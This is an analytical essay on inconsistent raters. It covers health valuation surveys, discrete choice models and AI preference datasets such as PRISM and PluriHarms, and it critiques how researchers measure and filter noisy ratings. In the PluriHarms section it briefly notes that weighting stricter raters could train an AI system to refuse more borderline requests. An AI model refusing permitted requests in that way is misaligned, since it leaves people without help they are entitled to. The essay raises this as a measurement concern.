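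The model also has a form of the β·d problem, because the answers depend only on m divided by s. If a conflict of values pulled people's leaning towards the middle, their answers would become less predictable even if they were no noisier. Researchers can separate the two effects only by assuming in advance how beliefs enter m and s, and a mistake in the equation for m can look like extra noise.

Also, s measures how hard it is to predict someone's answer from their beliefs, not how often they change it. Someone who is ambivalent about abortion in general may have thought about it for years and settled on yes after a rape and no for poverty. They might give these answers every time and still count as noisy because the equation for m doesn't capture their reasoning.

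Feeling torn also doesn't always mean caring more than other people do. In a survey of 437 people, *Polarization and Compromise* (1995) found that those whose core values conflicted tended to have weaker attitudes to abortion on most measures of strength. The measures were largely independent, so someone could be unsure of their view and still find the issue important. But a developer can't assume that every rater who wavers is agonizing over the choice.

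### A score difference of zero

The three raters who judged the advice about the father each picked each response five times. A reward model fitted to any one rater's picks gives a score difference of ln(5/5) = 0. If a fourth rater mildly prefers the response that respects the father's wishes and picks it 62% of the time, that response gets 53% of the pooled picks and the higher learned reward. The fourth rater's mild preference then determines the result, even though the torn rater has thought about the question far more.

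This is a good outcome if the torn rater's reasons cancel, because the fourth rater gains a little and the torn rater loses nothing overall. It is less good if the torn rater is uncertain. Suppose one response is better for this rater by 10 units, but nobody knows which. A blind choice would be right half the time, so finding out first would be worth 5 units on average. For a rater whose unknown gap is 0.1 units, finding out would be worth 0.05. The reward model shows a difference of zero for both raters, so it gives the developer no reason to investigate the torn rater's preference more closely, even though doing so is worth a hundred times as much.

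Developers could let raters say more than which response they prefer. The table shows what the three raters would probably do with some of the options.

| Rater | Tie button only | Tie and "cannot compare" buttons | Strength of preference | Strength of reasons for each response (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Tie | Tie | None | 1 and 1 |
| Can't rank them | A pick or a tie | "Cannot compare" | None or slight | Could be high or low |
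| Torn | A pick or a tie | Any of these | None or slight | 9 and 9 |

A tie button mainly helps indifferent raters, who no longer have to pick at random. It may do less for raters who would rather defer. In Gerasimou's two-option menus, people who could defer did so 12% of the time, picked one bundle 74.5% of the time and ticked both 13.5% of the time. People who couldn't defer picked one bundle 83.8% of the time and ticked both 16.2% of the time. If the groups were otherwise alike, removing the option to defer turned about three quarters of deferrals into single picks and about a quarter into apparent ties. Some people also choose a tie because they want to leave the choice to chance, not because they find the options equal.

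Adding a "cannot compare" button would let raters report those hesitations. It wouldn't show whether a rater lacked facts, had irreconcilable principles or had no opinion, so a developer would need to ask why. Raters would also need a reason to use the button honestly. Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people could say they were unsure whether they preferred a lottery or a sure amount. They also gave a best estimate of the amount at which they would switch, and only that estimate affected their pay, so they gained nothing by reporting their doubts accurately. A small charge, like Gerasimou's 30p for deferring, discourages people from using the button just to finish sooner.

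How the developer uses the answers matters as much as which buttons raters are given. Treating "cannot compare" as a tie would again train the reward model to score the two responses equally. If raters behave like the people in the experiments by Krijnen and colleagues, discarding these answers would remove many of the comparisons that raters find most important, and the reward model would learn mostly from easy or trivial pairs. Costa-Gomes and colleagues suggest letting people return to a question after they have thought about it, which would help those whose indecision is only tentative.

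Ratings of strength, such as the "slight" and "clear" preferences in MultiPref, record the net gap. They separate a mild preference from a strong one, but a torn rater and an indifferent one will both report little or no preference. To tell these two apart, a developer would have to ask about the reasons for each response separately. Psychologists have long measured ambivalence like this, and a widely used formula, which Megan Thompson, Mark Zanna and Dale Griffin published in 1995, combines the two ratings P and N:

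ambivalence = (P + N)/2 − |P − N|

The indifferent rater's ratings of 1 and 1 give a score of 1, and the torn rater's 9 and 9 give a score of 9. A rater with a clear preference, whose ratings are 9 and 1, scores −3. These scores still can't be used to compare preference intensity between people, because one person's 9 may be another's 6. But they could show which pairs a rater finds both important and hard. For such a pair, the developer could ask for a third response that meets both concerns, such as one that suggests trying paid care at home before a move.

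## Health surveys that drop or adjust for inconsistent respondents

Health economists have long had to decide how much an inconsistent respondent's answers should count. Public health services can't pay for every treatment, so many compare treatments by the quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) they provide. Economists calculate QALYs by multiplying the time someone spends in a health state by the value of that state, where 1 means full health and 0 means as bad as being dead. For example, five years in a state valued at 0.6 count as three QALYs.

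The values come from surveys. *Health state utilities for skeletal-related events secondary to bone metastases* explains that most agencies that assess treatments require values from the general population. Removing someone from the survey therefore takes away their say in how a health service spends public money.

One common method is the time trade-off. If a person finds six years in full health as good as ten years with severe pain, the value of living with that pain is 0.6. Another is the discrete choice experiment. People choose between descriptions of health states or treatments, and researchers fit a model much like Bradley–Terry to the choices. Wang and colleagues (2023) report that researchers increasingly use choice experiments to value health, especially in developing countries.

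### Whose answers researchers remove

Engel, Bansback and colleagues (2016), in *Exclusion Criteria in National Health State Valuation Studies*, reviewed 76 analyses of national surveys, most of which used time trade-off or a similar method. Researchers often removed people for logical inconsistencies, such as giving a health state a lower value than a plainly worse one. They also removed people who had valued fewer than three states or given every state the same value. The share of respondents removed ranged from zero to 65%. Those removed tended to be older, less educated and less healthy, so the surveys lost many of the people with the most experience of illness.

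In a survey in England, 996 people each valued ten health states from the EQ-5D-5L, a questionnaire that describes health by five levels of difficulty in each of five areas, such as mobility and pain. According to *Valuing health‐related quality of life*, 23 people gave all ten states the same value, and another 61 valued the worst possible state no lower than the mildest one they saw. The researchers removed all 84, about 8%. A companion paper, *New methods for modelling EQ‐5D‐5L value sets*, says they judged these answers implausible.

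*In search of a 'pan-European value set'* reports that Spain, Poland and Portugal excluded people only for "serious" inconsistencies, where someone valued the better health state more than 0.5 below the worse one. A person with a reversal of 0.4 would stay in the data in those countries, but a stricter rule could exclude them.

Removing people changes a state's average value by the share removed multiplied by the difference between their average and everyone else's. If the 84 people in England valued a severe state 0.6 higher than the others did, removing them lowered its average by about 0.05. If 65% of people were removed, a difference of 0.2 would shift the average by 0.13.

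Suppose a health service pays up to £20,000 per QALY, and a treatment gives patients a year of full health instead of a year in a state valued at 0.40. The service would pay up to £12,000 for it. If excluding some respondents lowers the state's value to 0.35, the limit rises to £13,000. So removing people who see little difference between states can make treatments look more valuable.

The English researchers kept some other respondents despite their doubtful answers. Of those left after the exclusions, 150 had valued more than one state at exactly 0. The researchers assumed that 0 was the lowest value these people were willing to give and treated it as "0 or lower", which allowed for the possibility that they saw some states as worse than death.

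### Reasonable answers that look irrational

Lancsar and Louviere (2006), in *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments*, ask whether researchers who remove such answers are investigating people's preferences or imposing their own. They argue that some answers that fail a researcher's rationality test reflect valid preferences, and that deleting them biases the sample and leaves less data for estimating everyone's values.

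One common test checks whether people always prefer more of a good thing. Suppose two clinics are identical except that one can see a patient tomorrow and the other has a two-week wait. Someone who picks the second clinic fails the test, but they may have assumed that a clinic with no waiting list must be unpopular for a reason. In *Rationalising the ‘irrational’*, Ryan, Watson and Entwistle (2009) asked people to think aloud while answering such questions. Some people whom the tests classed as irrational gave explanations that made sense, often because they had inferred things that weren't in the description.

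Researchers have also removed people who always choose by one feature. Louviere and Lancsar (2009) point out in *Choice experiments in health* that choosing this way isn't irrational either. A patient who always picks the most accurate test may think accuracy matters far more than a few days' wait. As in the Danish travel survey, the choices alone don't show whether the person weighed the options or used a shortcut.

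Some errors are genuine but harmless, because a choice model already allows for occasional slips and can use the answers of someone who makes them. If a careful person picks the plainly worse option 5% of the time, a survey with four test questions has a 19% chance of catching them at least once. With ten questions, the chance is 40%. If a survey removes anyone who makes a single error, adding test questions therefore removes a larger share of careful people.

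The case for exclusion is strongest when a respondent has misunderstood the task. Suppose 92% of people pick the better of two health states 90% of the time, while the other 8% read the scale backwards and pick it 10% of the time. The better state then gets 83.6% of the picks, and its estimated lead in log-odds falls from 2.2 to 1.6. Collecting more answers from the confused group won't correct this, because their errors consistently favor the worse state. Those answers also don't represent what these people want, so keeping them does little to make the survey fairer.

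In an earlier summary of the review, *Exclusion Criteria in National Health State Valuation Studies: A Systematic Review* (2014), Engel and colleagues say excluding respondents for poor data quality is defensible, depending on the definition of an inconsistency. They warn that it makes the values less representative if it systematically removes certain groups. The best solution would be to find out during the interview whether someone has misunderstood, and explain the question again. After the survey, researchers can only guess why someone gave all ten states a value of 0.9. It could be confusion, boredom or a firm belief that nobody should give up years of life.

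### Scale and taste

Even if researchers keep everyone, they still have to decide what a noisy person's answers mean. In a choice model, each feature of an option has a coefficient, which is the person's slope multiplied by their taste for that feature:

coefficient = β·w

Economists call β the scale and w the taste. In an invented example, two respondents choose between treatments that differ in how long patients live, whether they have severe pain and whether they can live independently.

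| Respondent | Coefficient for one more year of life | Coefficient for avoiding severe pain | Coefficient for independence | Pain relief, in years of life | Independence, in years of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 2 |
| B, with the slope doubled | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1 | 2 |

A and B have the same coefficient for independence, but this doesn't show that they care about it equally, because the coefficient also depends on the slope. If B answered again after a good night's sleep and the slope doubled, B's coefficient would be twice A's, although B's tastes hadn't changed. The last two columns remove the slope by dividing each coefficient by the one for a year of life, which the slope also multiplies. With either slope, B would give up two years of life to stay independent.

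Flynn, Louviere and colleagues (2010), in *Using discrete choice experiments to understand preferences for quality of life*, show why consistency matters when comparing groups. They studied a questionnaire on the quality of life of people aged 65 and over in Britain. People with any educational qualification chose more consistently, as did people with a better quality of life. A standard model can't separate differences in consistency from differences in values, so a noisier group can appear to care less about everything.

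They instead used a model that sorts people into groups by their pattern of answers and allows for different amounts of noise. One group, mostly women living alone, particularly disliked losing their independence. Men living alone and people living with a spouse were more concerned about social isolation. A difference in slope can't explain these different priorities, because it would raise or lower all of a person's coefficients together without changing their order. A third group, 6–10% of respondents, often misunderstood the task.

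The people with noisier answers had less education and a lower quality of life, like those Engel and colleagues found that researchers had removed. They can lose influence because researchers exclude them or, if researchers keep them, because their inconsistent choices cancel out in the pooled data.

### Can a model estimate each person's slope?

*The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (Fiebig, Keane and colleagues, 2007) proposes a model in which each person has their own slope and tastes. The average slope is fixed at 1 because choices reveal only the product of slope and taste. A single number, τ, describes how much slopes vary from person to person.

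They fitted the model to ten surveys about choices that included medical tests, holidays and pizza delivery. In all ten, models with varying slopes did better than the usual model without them on two measures that penalize extra complexity. These models better described people who almost always decided by one feature and people who chose nearly at random. Varying slopes also accounted for a larger share of the improvement in the surveys on medical tests and mobile phones than in the others, perhaps because those choices were more complicated.

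In a survey about whether to have a cervical smear test, the estimate of τ was 0.89. This implies that a woman one standard deviation above the middle of the range had a slope about six times as steep as a woman one standard deviation below it. To check the method, the researchers used the same model to generate 20 artificial datasets with τ set to 0.89, and their average estimate was almost exactly 0.89. Because the data came from the model itself, this shows only that the method works if the model's assumptions hold.

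Hess and Rose argue in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that the two can't be separated using choices alone. People with steeper slopes have larger coefficients across the board, but so do people who care more about every feature in the survey. A model that lets tastes vary together can therefore reproduce this pattern without any differences in slope.

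They demonstrate this with the Danish travel survey. They first assumed that tastes for time and money followed a bell curve. Adding a personal slope then improved the fit a great deal, by 307 points of log-likelihood (higher numbers mean a better fit), but it also made the bell curve more flexible. When they used a distribution that keeps the same shape after multiplication by a slope, the improvement almost vanished.

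| What the model allows | Spread of slopes (τ) | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Tastes vary independently, and slopes vary | 1.86 | −9,326.5 |
| Tastes can vary together, and everyone has the same slope | 0 | −9,326.7 |
| Tastes can vary together, and slopes vary | 0.12 | −9,323.9 |

Hess and Rose show that these models are formally equivalent and attribute the small differences in fit to simulation error. But in the first model, someone one standard deviation above the middle has a slope 6.4 times as steep as the middle person's, while in the second, everyone has the same slope. A researcher could cite these data in support of either account.

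Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and scale in mixed logit models*, add that the usual model, with correlated tastes, already allows for differences in slope, and that Fiebig and colleagues' model is a restricted version of it. Fiebig and colleagues describe the two approaches as different ways to specify how coefficients vary. Their model may still be useful for predicting choices, because it describes the variation with fewer parameters. But Hess and Rose are right that a better fit doesn't show that people differ in consistency rather than in how much they care.

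Linking slopes to measured characteristics, as Flynn and colleagues did with education, can help. So can combining the choices with separate questions about how engaged people were. Hess and Rose accept these approaches but warn that the slope may still reflect differences in taste that the model missed. Educated people might choose more consistently because they found the questions easier, or because the questions covered things that mattered more to them.

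The dispute now extends to AI training. In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) adapt a method that trains a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. They replace its fixed slope with a distribution of slopes, which they interpret as variation in the strength of preferences. This improved overall performance by 11.2 points for one small language model, Pythia-2.8B.

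Hess and Rose's argument casts doubt on the interpretation. The method averages over the same distribution of slopes for every comparison, so it treats two comparisons with the same reward difference alike, whoever made them. In effect, it replaces the S-shaped curve with one of a slightly different shape. The new curve may well fit the data better, but a better fit is not evidence that the method identifies which people care more.

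### Measuring preferences in years or money

Dividing by a common yardstick can change whose preference prevails. Suppose A and B must choose one treatment for both of them. Treatment x preserves independence but shortens life by a year compared with treatment y. A picks x 35% of the time and B picks it 57% of the time, so y gets most of the pooled picks. If B's slope doubles, B picks x 65% of the time and the pooled picks are tied.

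With treatment x, B gains two years and loses one, a net gain of one year. A gains half a year and loses one, a net loss of half a year. Treatment x therefore has the larger total benefit, whether or not B slept well before the survey.

This assumes that a year of life is worth the same to both. If it is worth half as much to B as to A, B's gain only equals A's loss, and if it is worth less than that, y is better. Choices between treatments can't show how much a year is worth to A compared with B, however many choices each makes. QALYs conventionally count a year in full health as 1 for everyone, which can be defended as treating people equally but doesn't measure how much each person values a year.

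Measuring preferences in money has the same problem. Hess (2026) explains in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* that a person's willingness to pay stays the same if all their coefficients change by the same factor, but changes if only their sensitivity to cost does. Suppose two patients dislike pain equally, but one has four times the other's income and is half as sensitive to cost. The richer patient will pay twice as much for the same relief, so adding up the amounts people would pay counts that patient's pain double.

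Adjusting for income might not correct for this, because the developer wouldn't know whether the richer patient minds the cost less or cares more about the pain. Hess notes that a model can separate these explanations only by assuming that everyone's choices are equally noisy, which brings back the original problem.

Some respondents also reject willingness to pay as a measure of value. *Monetary Valuation of a Quality-Adjusted Life Year (QALY) for Depressive Disorders* excluded people who would pay nothing for better health because "the government should pay". As is standard in such studies, the researchers took this answer to mean that these people hadn't understood that the question was hypothetical. But someone can understand the question and still object to putting a personal price on health care.

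Death is an even harder reference point. In *Rescaling quality of life values from discrete choice experiments*, Flynn, Louviere and colleagues (2008) analysed 282 older people's judgments of whether various described lives were worth living. Only 26% rated any of them as worse than death, and at least 14% volunteered that life is always worth living. Someone who would never choose death chooses life with a probability of exactly 1, which the model can fit only with an infinite utility gap.

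The researchers resampled the answers to see what would happen if more people were willing to rate a life as worse than death. The group's estimated average value for the worst life depended heavily on the share who were willing, falling from 0.26 to −0.13 as that share rose from 10% to 75%. The researchers recommend asking about lives that differ in length as well as quality, since a person who would never choose death may still prefer nine healthy years to ten in severe pain.

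For reward modelling, waiting time might be a practical measure of how much raters care. A developer could offer raters a weaker response immediately or a better one after a delay, and vary the delay. If a rater chooses each option equally often when the delay is 20 seconds, the better response is worth 20 seconds of waiting to them, however consistent their choices are at other delays. The developer could then add up seconds instead of choices, so that consistent raters would no longer count for more just because they are consistent.

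Noisy raters would have to answer more questions, because small errors in the yardstick's coefficient greatly change the ratio. If the developer estimated B's coefficient for a year of life as 0.1 instead of 0.3, independence would seem worth six years instead of two. Group estimates can go wrong too. When Hess and Rose assumed that all the Danish travellers had the same tastes and differed only in slope, the estimated value of an hour fell from 38 kroner to less than 9.

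Raters also differ in how much they mind waiting. Someone with a deadline might wait only five seconds for a response they care about a lot, while someone with a free afternoon might wait a minute for one they hardly care about. A developer who adds up the seconds raters are willing to wait gives more weight to people with time to spare, just as adding up money gives more weight to people with high incomes.

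## Repeated and similar items in two AI preference datasets

Unlike most health surveys, AI preference datasets rarely contain items that researchers can check against each other, because raters seldom see the same response twice. Ghafouri and colleagues found two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which people had scored identical or similar items, and concluded that many of the ratings don't express a preference. They recommend excluding such ratings or giving them less weight, for instance by multiplying each rater's labels by a consistency score. Either approach makes sense only if a low consistency score means the rater had no opinion.

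### What the raters did

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries, 1,396 of whom then talked with 21 language models. Each person chose what to talk about, though the researchers asked for some conversations about values and some about controversial subjects. Up to four models replied to the opening message. The person rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The top-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two replies for the person to rate at each turn.

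The researchers chose a slider partly because, unlike a simple choice, it lets people express how strongly they prefer one reply. They acknowledge that slider scores are harder to compare between people than rankings are.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Their example of a 0 was a question about the weather in Seattle, and their example of a 100 was a request for help with child trafficking. A language model had written 11 versions of each of 5,692 starting prompts, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. An algorithm then selected the 150, favouring borderline cases and taking at most two versions of any starting prompt. Prompts on the same theme can therefore differ in severity by design, and raters' scores reflected the intended level of harm (correlation 0.59).

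### Answers without opinions

Ghafouri and colleagues use two older ideas about surveys to guide their analysis. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to several political questions were only weakly related to the answers they gave when asked again later. He concluded that many respondents had no opinion on these questions. Such people may answer anyway to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant, and researchers call these answers non-attitudes.

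The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. For example, a treatment sounds better when described as having a 90% survival rate than a 10% death rate. Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference contains some information, because the considerations may matter to the person even if different ones would have come to mind on another day.

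In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person gave the same reply, from the same model to the same message, scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, and one as a real but unsettled view. They attributed the other four to misunderstanding or inattention, as when someone gave 91 and 50 to a reply that only repeated the user's message.

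Their main example of a non-attitude is a person who typed "Hello" and scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. An example of a constructed preference is a person who gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the reader was looking for.

The researchers classified the cases themselves, partly by considering whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about that kind of content. They decided that nobody could have one about a routine greeting, and they classified all 18 cases with greetings, thanks and similar messages as non-attitudes. They see this pattern as some evidence that their categories are meaningful, but it follows largely from how they defined the categories. They acknowledge that others might classify borderline cases differently,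 but they do not report checking whether independent coders would have agreed.

The person who typed "Hello" may still have had an opinion, because people in PRISM saw replies side by side and may have scored each one relative to the others. "Hi there!" could get a high score next to a reply that ignored the greeting and a low score next to a warmer one. Someone who scored this way would give the same reply very different scores, but might still make the same choice between any two replies every time. Slider scores can therefore make someone look much less consistent than their choices would.

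### Were these repeats?

Ghafouri and colleagues describe the 44 cases as ratings made on different occasions, but this seems doubtful for some of them. In one case, the user thanked the model for helpful advice, and the reply mentioned investing money. The user is unlikely to have typed this message twice and received an identical reply each time. More probably, the model produced the same reply twice in one turn, and the user scored both copies.

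Four of the nine published examples from PRISM include a score of exactly 50. If the slider started in the middle, the raters may not have moved it for those scores. In that case the rater had an opinion but recorded it only once. The greeting is a better example of a true repeat, because a single model could not have produced three copies in one turn.

Kirk and colleagues had already examined cases in which one person scored identical replies, nearly all from different models replying to the same message. The median gap between their scores was 1 point and the average was 5.8. This shows that people usually notice when two replies are the same, but not that they would give the same score a week later. Ghafouri and colleagues classified only cases with gaps of 15 points or more, so their 44 cases don't show how common large gaps are.

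Their wider figures don't settle this either, because their two rates for PRISM are very different. In the main text, 136 of 683 pairs of similar items (19.9%) have scores at least 15 points apart. In a robustness appendix, 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (54.9%) do, at the same similarity threshold.

The larger pool probably consists mostly of different replies to the same message. Kirk and colleagues count 42,306 pairs of replies to opening messages in PRISM, close to the pool's 43,933. If so, a gap of 15 points usually means only that the rater liked one model's reply better than another's.

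Ghafouri and colleagues also write that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores to 56.4% of the similar pairs they rated. That figure is close to the 54.9% in the larger pool and hard to reconcile with 19.9%, so it probably has the same problem. A rater who gave every reply the same score would be the most consistent by such a measure.

Even the smaller figure, 136 pairs, includes many that aren't repeats. In 70 pairs, the message was the same but the replies were different. In another 21, the replies were identical but came from different models. One more pair had slightly different messages, which leaves 44 repeats.

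PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts, so the researchers compared scores for seven pairs of similar ones. People's scores differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 comparisons (35.7%). But the researchers judged that only three of the seven pairs made the same request in different words. In the other four, one prompt was worse, for example because it asked for more graphic detail about cruelty to an animal. By the definitions in their appendix, about 106 of the 240 large gaps came from people who scored the worse prompt higher, as a careful reader should.

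The three equivalent pairs are better evidence that wording affects scores. On these, 16.7% of the gaps were larger than 30 points. Two of the prompts asked how to run a nuclear reactor while overriding its safety systems, and one person scored them 100 and 0. However, their average scores were 80 and 65, so raters may have seen a difference that the researcher who paired the prompts did not.

### The inconsistency ratio

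The most striking result in the study concerns all the PluriHarms prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues used language models to sort the prompts into harm themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater and each theme with at least five prompts, they calculated:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance in random groups of the same rater's scores

The random groups contain as many prompts as the theme. The researchers interpret a ratio well below 1 as a sign of stable preferences and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones. Raters with below-median ratios gave harm scores averaging 13.19 points higher than those of the other raters. The correlation between a rater's ratio and their average harm score was −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistent raters are systematically more permissive.

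But the ratio measures how much a rater's scores differ between prompts, and no rater scored the same prompt twice. The table shows the ratio for three invented raters.

| Rater | Scores for five prompts, mildest to most severe | Variance within the theme | Variance in random groups | Ratio | Average of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 1,000 | 800 | 1.25 | 50 |
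| Guessing | 70, 10, 90, 30, 50 | 1,000 | 800 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Strict | 90, 92, 94, 96, 98 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 81 |

Unlike the guessing rater, the careful rater distinguishes mild prompts from severe ones and would give much the same scores next month. Both have the same ratio because the formula ignores which prompt got which score. It also counts differences between prompts against the rater, whereas the index for expert judges counts differences between items in the judge's favour.

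The strict rater gives a score of about 4 to the one prompt in seven that seems harmless and scores between 90 and 98 to all the others, so scores within a theme of harmful prompts vary little. Random groups include some harmless prompts, so their variance is large and the ratio is tiny. The strict rater has a much lower ratio than the careful rater and an average harm score 31 points higher, although the two might be equally consistent if they scored the same prompts again.

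The correlation of −0.65 could therefore arise partly because strict raters bunch their scores near the top and partly because careless raters scatter theirs around the middle. Asking the same people to rate some of the prompts again would show how much each explanation contributes. Until someone does this, the correlation is poor support for giving low-ratio raters more weight. That weighting would raise the harm scores, and an AI system trained on them would probably refuse more borderline requests.

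The researchers also tried to predict the ratio from raters' age, education, income, politics and psychological traits, but found no useful predictors. They conclude that developers can't screen out inconsistent people in advance. This is surprising, because less educated people often chose less consistently in the lottery experiments and the surveys. One possible reason is that the ratio measures something other than consistency.

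In the researchers' statistical model, differences between themes accounted for about half of the remaining variation in the ratio, while differences between raters accounted for only about 11%. In a dataset where people rate different prompts, a weight based on this ratio would therefore depend heavily on which themes each person happened to get.

### How many verdicts change

Ghafouri and colleagues write in their summary that removing the most inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts and moves average ratings by over 13 points. Both figures seem too high for the effects described.

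The 13.19 points are the difference between the steadier half of the raters and the other half. The average over all raters lies midway between theirs, so removing the less steady half would raise it by about 6.6 points.

For the verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and counted the prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. They did this with all the raters, with only the steadier half and with only the less steady half. Compared with using all the raters, using the steadier half changed 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%), and using the less steady half changed 11. The 18.6% probably comes from adding the two numbers, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. But a developer filtering out inconsistent raters would keep only the steadier half, so the relevant figure is 11.3%.

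Some verdicts would change even if a developer removed half of the raters at random, because PluriHarms has many borderline prompts. If the share of raters who find a prompt harmful were spread evenly between 10% and 90% across the prompts, keeping a random 50 of the 100 raters would change the majority on about seven or eight prompts. Keeping the steadier half changed 17 verdicts, about twice as many, which fits with these raters being stricter. Keeping the other half changed 11, which is not far above the random figure.

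Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting raters in this way would produce a better reward model. Their broader recommendation, to include some repeated items in every preference dataset, is sound. They estimate that repeating 5% of items would add only about 5% to the cost.

### Fitting each rater's own scale

If people use sliders differently, a developer could correct for this without deciding who is reliable. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, does this for both datasets with a formula like the one for wine judges:

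score = a + c·r + e

Here r is the learned reward from a model trained on everyone's preferences, a is the rater's starting level, c is how many slider points the rater adds for each unit of reward, and e is random error. (This c is not the slope β, which describes choices.) Like a hierarchical model, the method blends each person's own a and c with the group average. The weight on a person's own estimate is

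τ²/(τ² + V)

where τ² is how much the true values vary between people and V is the uncertainty in this person's estimate. If τ² is 4 and V is 1, the person's own estimate gets a weight of 0.8. If V is 12, it gets 0.25.

Fitting an individual line for each person makes the predictions of their scores more accurate. On PRISM, it reduced the typical error by 8.58%, from 25.5 points with one line for everybody to 23.3. On PluriHarms, the reduction was 9.66%. When Raj fitted the individual lines to each person's earlier PRISM ratings and tested them on later ones, the reduction was still 7.55%, so people's use of the slider seems fairly stable over a task that took 70 minutes on average. But predictions got worse for 28% of raters.

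Most of the improvement on PRISM came from adjusting the starting level, a. This alone reduced the error by 7.46%, while adjusting c alone reduced it by only 0.74%. The method therefore mostly accounts for some people giving higher scores overall, which doesn't affect their choices between replies.

The method also can't improve predictions of which reply a person prefers. Suppose two replies have rewards of 1 and 3. A rater with a = 20 and c = 5 should score them at 25 and 35, and one with a = 50 and c = 15 should score them at 65 and 95. Both prefer the second reply, as the original model predicted. The adjustment can't reverse the order as long as c is positive. The model ordered 68.3% of pairs correctly both before and after the adjustment.

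Raj found that developers can improve this share by relabeling the training pairs with the adjusted rewards and then training a new model on them. With one language model, accuracy on new people's preferences rose by 12.9 percentage points. This is consistent with the argument above, because the new model learns from different labels and can order replies differently.

### What a steep scale means

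A large c might look like a sign of caring, since small improvements move that rater's slider a long way. But c depends on how the rater uses the slider and on how well the reward model fits the rater's taste:

c = (correlation between the rater's scores and the rewards) × (spread of the scores / spread of the rewards)

Suppose the rewards have a standard deviation of 1. One rater uses the whole slider, with a standard deviation of 30 points, but has unusual tastes, so their scores have a correlation of only 0.2 with the rewards. A second rater uses a narrow range, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and has typical tastes, with a correlation of 0.6. Both have c = 6. The first rater may have strong feelings that the reward model doesn't capture, or may just like extreme scores.

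If a developer used c as a weight, people with unusual tastes would lose influence because the model predicts their choices badly. It does so partly because it learned from everyone's pooled preferences, in which their tastes were outnumbered. Retraining with these weights would make the problem worse.

The starting level a is ambiguous too. Kirk and colleagues describe one person who usually gives scores in the seventies and another who usually gives scores of 20 or less. The second person may be a harsh marker, or may come from a community whose questions the models answer badly. A developer should adjust the scores if the person is a harsh marker, but if the models' answers are bad, the adjustment would erase a real complaint. The researchers point out that PRISM can't distinguish the two explanations.

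### Agreeing with oneself and with others

In PRISM, eight people scored the same reply to "hello", and their scores ranged from 21 to 100. Across 40 such cases, Kirk and colleagues found an average range of 35 points between people, compared with an average gap of 5.8 points when one person scored identical replies, mostly within a single turn.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report a similar contrast in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. They asked eight people to rate the similarity of pairs of chatbot responses on a five-point scale. When people saw a pair again, their second rating was within one point of their first. Agreement between people was low to moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 to 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The test of self-agreement is lenient, since two ratings picked at random from five points are within one point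 52% of the time. But if the pattern is real, these raters had settled views that differed from other people's.

Raters can also agree more with each other than with their own earlier scores. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025) had people score Estonian texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective). Two of the raters scored 250 of the texts again four months later. Their new scores correlated with their own earlier scores at 0.58 and 0.42, but with each other at 0.68.

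This is puzzling under the usual theory of measurement, which treats each score as a stable opinion plus an independent error. On that theory, the correlation between two raters can't exceed the square root of the product of each rater's correlation with themselves, which here is √(0.58 × 0.42), or 0.49. The observed correlation of 0.68 is well above this limit.

The way the researchers chose the texts probably explains this. They picked 220 of the 250 because one person's first score was more than 50 points from the average of the other two. This selects texts that someone had probably misread, scored by mistake or scored differently than they would have on another day. The second scores weren't selected this way, so they agreed with each other about as well as these two raters' scores did across the whole dataset, where the correlation was 0.63. A developer who repeats only the disputed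 items will therefore make raters look less consistent than they are.

The other texts in the batch may also have affected the raters' scores. One rater thought that after several subjective texts in a row they had begun to look for signs of objectivity. Both raters recognized some of the texts but didn't remember their earlier scores, so memory probably didn't inflate their consistency.

### What one repeat can show

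The task in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is closer to ordinary preference labelling. Ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. They did so in 17 of the 29 comparisons (59%) where they had first called one response "slightly better", which implies a rate of 74% in the other 46.

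This is consistent with people repeating strong preferences more reliably than weak ones, but with so few comparisons the difference could be chance. People could also answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a failure to repeat, so 59% may be better than guessing. The researchers responded by testing their models only on pairs where someone had called a response "much better", which gives cleaner data but leaves out mild preferences.

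A repeat rate of 68% doesn't show how many of the labels are non-attitudes, because at least two explanations fit it, even ignoring the "about the same" answers. Raters might have firm preferences on 36% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest, which gives 36% plus half of 64%, or 68%. Or they might have a mild preference on every pair and choose the response they prefer 80% of the time, which gives 0.8² + 0.2², also 68%. In the first case, almost two thirds of the labels contain no information. In the second, they all contain some, and a developer who discarded the labels that changed would lose useful data.

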